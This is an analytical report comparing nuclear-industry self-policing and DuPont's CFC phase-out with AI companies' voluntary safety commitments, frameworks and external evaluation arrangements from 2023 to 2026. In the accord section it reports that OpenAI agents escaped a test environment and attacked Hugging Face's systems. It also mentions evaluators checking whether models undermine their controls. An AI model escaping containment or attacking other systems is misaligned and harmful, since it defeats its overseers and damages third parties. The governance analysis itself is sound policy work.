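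By the odds rule, secrecy alone is only weak evidence against a company, because honest and dishonest companies both keep their inspection reports private. It matters much more who else sees the bad news and whether they can act on it. Cigarette makers kept their findings from everyone who could have acted on them. A utility with a poor INPO grade had to face 25 other chief executives, its insurer and, if the problems were serious enough, the regulator.

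Secrecy still disadvantaged people living near the plants. TMI-Alert reports that in September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor had to order Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand over files on Peach Bottom, and that the company appealed. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders also can't easily tell whether it missed the trouble at Davis-Besse or warned the owner and was ignored.

### Which conditions hold for AI companies

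Ellis subtitled his slides "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" He credited INPO's success to the personal involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, industry support, accountability, and independence from both its members and the regulator. But he listed advantages that other industries lack. Utilities had experienced one accident that transformed the industry, mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology, and had few secrets to protect from one another.

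Newcomers to nuclear power lack several of these advantages, and many have been slow to join INPO. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to gain full membership, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower was already building a plant and preparing to apply for an operating licence.

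Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether insurers could discipline frontier AI companies. Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. So an insurer makes the world safer only if this is positive:

*net effect = harm prevented by the insurer's demands − extra harm from moral hazard*

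An insurer helps most when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 million. An insurer that had to pay for all the damage would charge at least $100 million a year, giving the company a reason to reduce the whole risk. This works only if the insurer can measure the risk and has enough money to pay.

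| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident threatens all | Yes, after 1979 | Probably; Trout discusses the damage an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's reputation |
| Members can inspect one another | Yes, with similar reactors and few secrets | Difficult, because rivals guard their methods |
| Competition is weak | Mostly, since utilities served separate regions | No; Trout describes a race for market share |
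| An insurer rewards safety | Yes, NEIL | Not for catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude |
| A regulator can stop operations | Yes, the NRC | Partly; the European Union can restrict a model's sale, but the United States has no agency that licenses models as the NRC licenses reactors |

AI companies therefore have a motive to police one another but few ways to do it. Their joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, does not grade its members. Some companies give external evaluators access, but those evaluators cannot raise the companies' insurance premiums.

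Trout doubts that a suitable insurer would appear on its own. He proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual like NEIL, and forbid each company from simply insuring itself through a subsidiary. Each would then have to help pay for its rivals' accidents, which would give it a reason to want them inspected. (Trout works for an AI insurance company that might gain from such a law, though it did not fund the paper.)

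His proposal would not address deliberate attacks, which he says insurance cannot prevent. It would also have to overcome the companies' secrecy. NEIL can base its premiums partly on the judgement of inspectors who have spent two weeks inside a plant, and an AI mutual would need inspectors with similar access to its members' laboratories.

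## DuPont and the ozone layer: a producer that came to support a ban

Nuclear utilities changed their practices after a public accident, but the harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was invisible, and for years only scientists' calculations pointed to it. DuPont, the American chemical company that was the largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits on them for a decade and then helped bring about a worldwide ban.

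### The product and the 1974 warning

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that General Motors' laboratories developed in the 1920s. DuPont sold them as Freon. They are not flammable or toxic, which made them ideal for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, in plastic foam and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a business history written with help from DuPont officials.

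In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, set out the two reactions that follow:

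*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then loses its oxygen, and the chlorine can react with more ozone. Scientists believed one chlorine atom could destroy about a thousand ozone molecules before another reaction removed it. Rowland predicted that emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually destroy 7 to 13% of the ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and probably cause more skin cancer.

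This was hard to check by measuring ozone. The modeled loss by 1975 was at most about 2%, while ozone at middle latitudes varied by 25% between seasons. CFCs also rise slowly to the ozone layer, so ozone would keep falling for ten years or more after production stopped. A panel of the US National Academies warned in July 1975 that by the time anyone measured a loss directly, it would be too late to avoid a worse one.

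### A promise with conditions

In a nearly full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was prepared to stop making the offending compounds "should reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting ozone. This was more specific than anything the cigarette makers had promised in their Frank Statement, because DuPont named both a trigger and an action. But it did not say what evidence would count as reputable or who would decide. It also said that CFCs would have no significant effect during the three years that scientists needed to get definitive information.

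DuPont and the other producers also paid for research on the disputed question itself, something the tobacco companies had mostly avoided doing. Their programme included measuring reaction rates and developing an instrument to detect chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. The producers had committed only $1 to $1.2 million by the end of 1975, compared with $14.2 million in federal funding in that fiscal year alone.

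Meanwhile, DuPont lobbied against early regulation and warned that CFCs supported over 200,000 American jobs. About two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace paper.

Some customers acted before the science was settled. The consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, other companies followed, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban and were left with more factories than they needed.

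DuPont's three years also ran out in 1978. In 1979 the company still objected that nobody had detected any ozone depletion and that the estimates rested on "uncertain projections". This was literally true, but the National Academies panel had already explained why waiting for detection was dangerous. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) reported that a DuPont scientist was still arguing in print in 1982 that CFCs did not last long in the atmosphere. The company's scientists later acknowledged that researchers had largely settled that question in the 1970s.

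### The Alliance and the "mature" market

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, DuPont took the lead in organising the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and the businesses that bought from them. The producers realised that small firms in every congressional district would impress legislators more than a few large chemical companies could. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" telling him what he was about to do to their refrigeration businesses.

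SourceWatch's *Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy* is part of a series by critics on front groups and corporate spin. The label "front group" fits the Alliance poorly, because it had CFCs in its name and its members depended on them. Still, a senator visited by a local repair firm may not have known how large a part DuPont had played in setting up the group.

The evidence then shifted in the industry's favour when, in 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecasts of eventual ozone depletion from 10–15% to 2–4%. The new Reagan administration had little interest in further rules, and DuPont all but stopped its research on substitutes. (Linden puts its spending on them in the late 1970s at $15 million; Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says $70 million.) A company that sincerely followed the evidence might well have cut back its research at that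 point.

But one of the reassuring forecasts assumed that CFC production would stay flat. DuPont's representatives said at meeting after meeting that the market was "mature". In 1984, when the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said it was growing, a DuPont manager who advised the Alliance called him irresponsible. Cicerone was right. Production rose by roughly 7% a year.

DuPont officials later insisted that they had not known until 1986 that the market would grow, and one pointed out that sales looked flat between 1980 and 1983. A deep recession in 1982 makes their claim partly believable, but a trade paper had forecast growth of 4 to 5% a year as early as March 1983, and DuPont had helped to develop the industry's system for counting production. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had accepted the company's assurances, concluded that they were lies. They may instead have been wishful thinking,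 though that is harder to believe of the company that sold the most.

### From a cap to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. They could not yet say whether CFCs had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began an internal review that allowed for rising CFC production. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. They advised capping production at its current level, and senior management agreed.

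DuPont announced the change that September, after the Alliance made a similar announcement. The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but it now supported a treaty to limit them worldwide. It added that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if there were incentives. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to cut production by about half before the end of the century.

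That same month, scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole. C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine, reported that as the plane entered, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone fell sharply. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

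On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. It is unclear whether Heckert knew what the panel was about to report when he wrote to the senators.

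The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* pointed out that the announcement gave no timetable. Later that year, Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, committed the company to finishing by the turn of the century.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont says it followed the science. In the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Richard E. Heckert* (1994), Heckert said the company decided within three days of receiving the definitive study. In *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007), McFarland told Congress that DuPont had acted voluntarily, more than two years before governments agreed on a full phase-out.

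The dates support this account of March 1988. The panel had found ozone losses above places where many people live, which came much closer to the "health hazard" of the 1975 promise than a hole over Antarctica did. The account fits 1986 less well. In its September statement DuPont still described the uncertainties as large, but it now cited them as a reason for limits, having earlier cited them as a reason to wait. The internal review reached a different answer because of growth in production, which outsiders had been pointing out for at least two years. Heckert also recalled that DuPont had worked on alternatives throughout, but Linden agrees with Maxwell and Briscoe that the company had largely abandoned them in the early 1980s.

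A second explanation is that DuPont stood to profit from a ban. The two main CFCs had been barely profitable since the late 1970s, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making the substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few rivals could do it. A producer that sold a third of its former volume at five times the price would increase its revenue by two-thirds. Nobody would pay that price while CFCs were legal, so only a ban could create the market.

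However, the higher price of substitutes was already known in 1980, when DuPont was fighting regulation instead of asking for it. The profit was also uncertain. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the main substitutes were at least five years away and that one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies then switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

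The threat of American rules explains the timing of the 1986 turn better. Steed and the Alliance's director thought strict national regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted, and EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Under a purely American rule, European competitors could have kept selling, as they had in 1978. A treaty would bind them too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that they would gain no advantage from it. The company also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

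"Inevitable" may have been too strong, since declassified papers described by the National Security Archive (2024) show an administration sharply divided over the treaty. By March 1988 DuPont was ahead of the formal rules. The EPA's December 1987 proposal would only have halved production by 1998, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported. The agency's head did not call for going beyond the treaty to a complete phase-out until September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times. But DuPont's officials expected the panel's findings to bring faster rules, and one vice-president urged his colleagues to make their announcement before a competitor did and get the public credit.

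There is little evidence for the remaining explanation, that DuPont feared lawsuits. Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention it among the company's reasons, and a patient with skin cancer would have struggled to trace the illness to one company's gas. DuPont officials might not have told historians about such a motive, though, so it can't be ruled out.

The most likely account combines the first three. The prospect of regulation made costly substitutes worth developing, which led DuPont to support a cap in 1986, and the panel's report determined when it gave up CFCs altogether. Maxwell and Briscoe regard 1986 as the turning point, because customers would start to abandon a product that might run short. If so, DuPont gave up less with its 1988 announcement than it appeared to, and by the odds rule the announcement was only moderate evidence of sincerity. A manager at its British rival ICI said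 at the time that everyone could already see CFCs were finished.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met

DuPont eventually kept its 1975 promise, and until then its critics could quote the promise against it. The promise's weakness was that DuPont judged the evidence itself. By Linden's figures, the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988, while the company was disputing whether the evidence was good enough.

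A stronger promise would have included a measurement, a threshold and an outside judge. For example, DuPont could have agreed to stop if the National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss above 10%. It would then have had to stop by 1980, when the Academy's estimate was 16%. But two or three years later the estimate was below 5%, and DuPont would have looked foolish for giving up a valuable product. A trigger based on unsettled science can be met too early as well as too late, so a promise should include what the company will do if the estimate changes. The same is true of the triggers that AI companies write into their safety frameworks.

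### Judging motive and effect separately

DuPont's support was useful even though it was self-interested. Its change of position broke the industry's united opposition to a treaty, and its phase-out plan made a full ban look feasible before governments agreed to one in 1990. Maxwell and Briscoe describe partnerships between environmentalists and self-interested companies as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Observers should therefore judge a company's sincerity separately from whether the rule it supports would reduce harm, including when an AI executive calls for regulation or slower development.

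Motive is still worth studying because it helps predict where the support will end. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone, and in 1990 it argued against limits on them. That January it also testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991, after new evidence of faster ozone depletion, DuPont brought its own deadline forward to 1996, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

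Support for one law is also a poor guide to a company's view of another. DuPont helped Congress write a general law on toxic substances in 1976, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to back a law on cleaning up waste sites, while it was resisting limits on CFCs. Ozone was an unusually easy case because there were only a handful of producers, substitutes were feasible, and the costs were spread thinly over millions of refrigerators. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would have none of these advantages. DuPont, which had bought the oil company Conoco in 1981, became a founding member of the Global Climate Coalition. By 2007 it had also helped found a business group that called for mandatory cuts in greenhouse gases.

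## Voluntary safety promises by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made many safety promises to governments and the public since 2023. They usually judge for themselves whether they have kept these promises, as DuPont did with its 1975 promise about CFCs.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until binding rules on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no system to check whether they did. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

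*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, is the most thorough check on whether the companies kept their promises. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with the other two.

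The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, or four questions.

| Commitment | Average score | What explains the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% | Companies that make no such content passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
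| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to sell it |
| Researching risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
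| Red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The 17% figure comes from the paper's abstract. The figure in the results section is 23%, because Palantir has full marks for security in one chart but zero in the text.

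A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence; it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company may guard its model weights well and have a good reason not to explain how. Still, at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the security questions, so companies did not have to stay completely silent. Some zeros also reflect promises that fit the company poorly, since several signatories build few models of their own.

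The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour, because there are none from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Researchers who evaluated Responsible Care, by contrast, could compare members with non-members. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

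The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's non-profit safety association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It may have helped, since it publishes guidance on safety frameworks and lets members share information about risks privately. But its members are large developers with more models to report on and more staff to write the reports, and they would probably have outscored Adobe or Salesforce without it.

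### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some had also signed the White House list, and the new signatories included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

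This promise was far more demanding than any of the White House commitments, and it had a deadline. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, and outsiders noticed because it had named a date. It released Grok 4 in July and published the finished framework in August.

Three companies had published frameworks before the summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a few days before the Seoul meeting. The documents share enough structure that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes a comparison of their common elements. A typical framework works in three steps:

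1. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability, during development or before release.
3. If a model has the ability or comes close to it, the company applies stronger safeguards before going further. These may include tighter security for the weights and filters that block dangerous answers.

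These triggers are more precise than DuPont's "reputable evidence". But the AI company usually writes the test, runs it and interprets the result, and it can rewrite the framework.

### How three companies revised their frameworks

All three have done so, and they have added promises as well as removing them.

| Date and company | Weakened or dropped | Strengthened or added | Nearest release |
|---|---|---|---|
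| February 2025, Google DeepMind | | Plans for detecting a model that deceives its developers; more detailed security recommendations | The day before a wider release of Gemini 2.0 |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion as a tracked danger; a new clause allowed looser safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Reports on whether safeguards work | The day before o3 |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Protection of weights against sophisticated insiders, as part of the security standard for its more dangerous models | | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
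| September 2025, Google DeepMind | | Harmful manipulation as a tracked danger; safety reviews before some large-scale internal uses | About two months before Gemini 3 |
| February 2026, Anthropic | The promise to stop training a more capable model unless adequate safeguards were ready | Regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases | A week after Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it would handle the danger through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Five months later, Google DeepMind began tracking a closely related danger. Companies can reasonably disagree about which dangers belong in a framework, so the removal alone is weak evidence of bad faith.

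The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 change makes it harder to excuse. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the stricter security standard, and the company narrowed that standard eight days before the release. Anthropic did list the change among the policy's revisions and apply the remaining safeguards. An honest company might also discover only at the last moment that a requirement was unrealistic, but an insincere one would have a much stronger reason to relax a rule just before the rule became a burden. By the odds rule, such a change should therefore count against a company more than one made a year earlier.

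The February 2026 change removed the most important promise in Anthropic's original policy. The company replaced it with a narrower promise to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests of dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, which made fixed thresholds hard to apply.

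OpenAI had argued from competition before Anthropic did, in its April 2025 clause, though it promised to announce publicly any use of the clause and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind had also written, in February 2025, that some of its safeguards should be read as recommendations for the whole industry, because one developer's precautions achieve little if others skip them.

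The argument has some force, because the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one continues. DuPont likewise wanted a treaty that would bind its European competitors. But the argument is also convenient for a company that never intended to stop, and each of these companies knew about its competitors when it made its original promise. A company that believes the argument should welcome a binding rule on every company, so its lobbying is a useful test of its sincerity.

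A company can also keep its framework unchanged but fail to do what it promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests and published a first, short one about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The signatories had promised to be open about their testing but had set no deadline for publishing after a release, so neither side could cite one to settle the dispute.

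### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Computing power is expensive and AI laboratories compete for it, so keeping this promise would have been a costly signal.

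The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, a day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the company dissolved the team that week. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

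OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question, and the wording made the promise hard to check. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which is a shrinking part of the total as the company grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units at the start and gave the team 5 units a year for four years, for a total of 20. If its computing power tripled every year, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule, so it could still say that it has until July 2027, when the four years end. It could also say that safety work elsewhere in the company counts. The reports from inside the team are good evidence that OpenAI did not treat the promise as most readers had understood it.

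*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, lists Superalignment as the first of four safety teams that the company dissolved in about two years. The last was the Preparedness team, which shared its name with OpenAI's safety framework. A team's work may continue after the team is closed, but it's harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for it.

The same critics also describe a promise OpenAI kept. In October 2025, to get approval for its restructuring, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gave it one year to add a director to its non-profit foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics complain that this was the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both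 boards. Even so, a specific requirement, a deadline and an official who could act on a breach were enough to get OpenAI to do the minimum.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

The largest voluntary agreement since Seoul followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

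Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to take four steps:

1. Adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems.
2. Give staff inside the company enough authority to oversee those controls.
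3. Bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up an independent committee of its board to review the results.

The companies accepted no penalty for failing to do any of this. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". But none of the four steps lets one company inspect another, and each company chooses its own auditor. Nuclear utilities did police one another, by lending inspectors to INPO and hearing each other's grades.

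The signatories presented it as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said innovation and safety did not conflict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law.

In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. An audit or internal control that exists after September 2026 therefore isn't necessarily a result of the accord. The reporters also found outside experts divided. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of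 putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the agreement's lack of penalties matters. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that the law would already punish companies that neglected these problems. Safety advocates answered that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

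The government's other main scheme for checking models is also voluntary. Since June, companies have been able to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but the agencies cannot block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The accord became somewhat more concrete over the following two months. Trump had talked of a board of about ten people to oversee it. A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the six companies, and the White House announced the first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

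| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models; choose an outside auditor; publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic standards of its own for the controls; try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

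Anyone will be able to check in January whether a company has announced a team, an auditor and a plan, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. However, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish or for their findings to be published, though some evaluators plan to report publicly. The companies have also agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting. Appointments were easy promises for the cigarette makers too, so the January checks will reveal less about a company than how it responds when its auditor reports a serious problem.

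### Who checks, and on what terms

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an external evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing from readers that was important to the conclusions.

Evaluators have often worked under terms that let the company decide what was published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers could know this only because the reviewers disclosed it in the review, which would not have been published if Anthropic had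 used its veto.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, but the terms that followed differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
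|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like: six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A handful of models, selected safety tests, and records of past training and testing; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Veto | None | None over the report as a whole, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI sees the report first and can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

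The terms for METR come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

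In November, OpenAI announced Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, as one of four assessors, along with METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the first phase lasts six weeks, that OpenAI must approve the staff, that Transluce takes no payment, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo has a longer assignment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. OpenAI's rules, published in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also let it ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay lets a company fix a security hole before criminals read about it, but a long one could keep bad news from the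 public until after a product launch.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

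Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the White House accord but falls short of what Altman had promised two months earlier. That verdict seems fair. When OpenAI announced the programme, it cited the accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. A company with several overlapping promises can report on the one that is easiest to meet, so observers should check the company against the most demanding one.

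The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it privately. The Hugging Face attack began at that stage, and testing the finished product could not have caught it. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. It can, however, say which of its requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, so readers of both reports should at least learn how much is missing.

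Anthropic's terms are better on paper, but their value depends on METR's independence. A month before Anthropic published the details, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

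These are serious weaknesses, though expelling METR would also hurt Anthropic by attracting attention. In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and people in the field responded with calls for new regulation. This shows that METR can publish findings that cause trouble, but it was not a severe test, because Anthropic's leaders give similar warnings themselves. A finding that contradicted one of Anthropic's own risk reports would be a better test.

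Who reads the unredacted findings also matters. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO's private criticism achieved little until people with power over the company were about to see it. Transluce will give its complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. The committee can press the company, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the accord's auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders.

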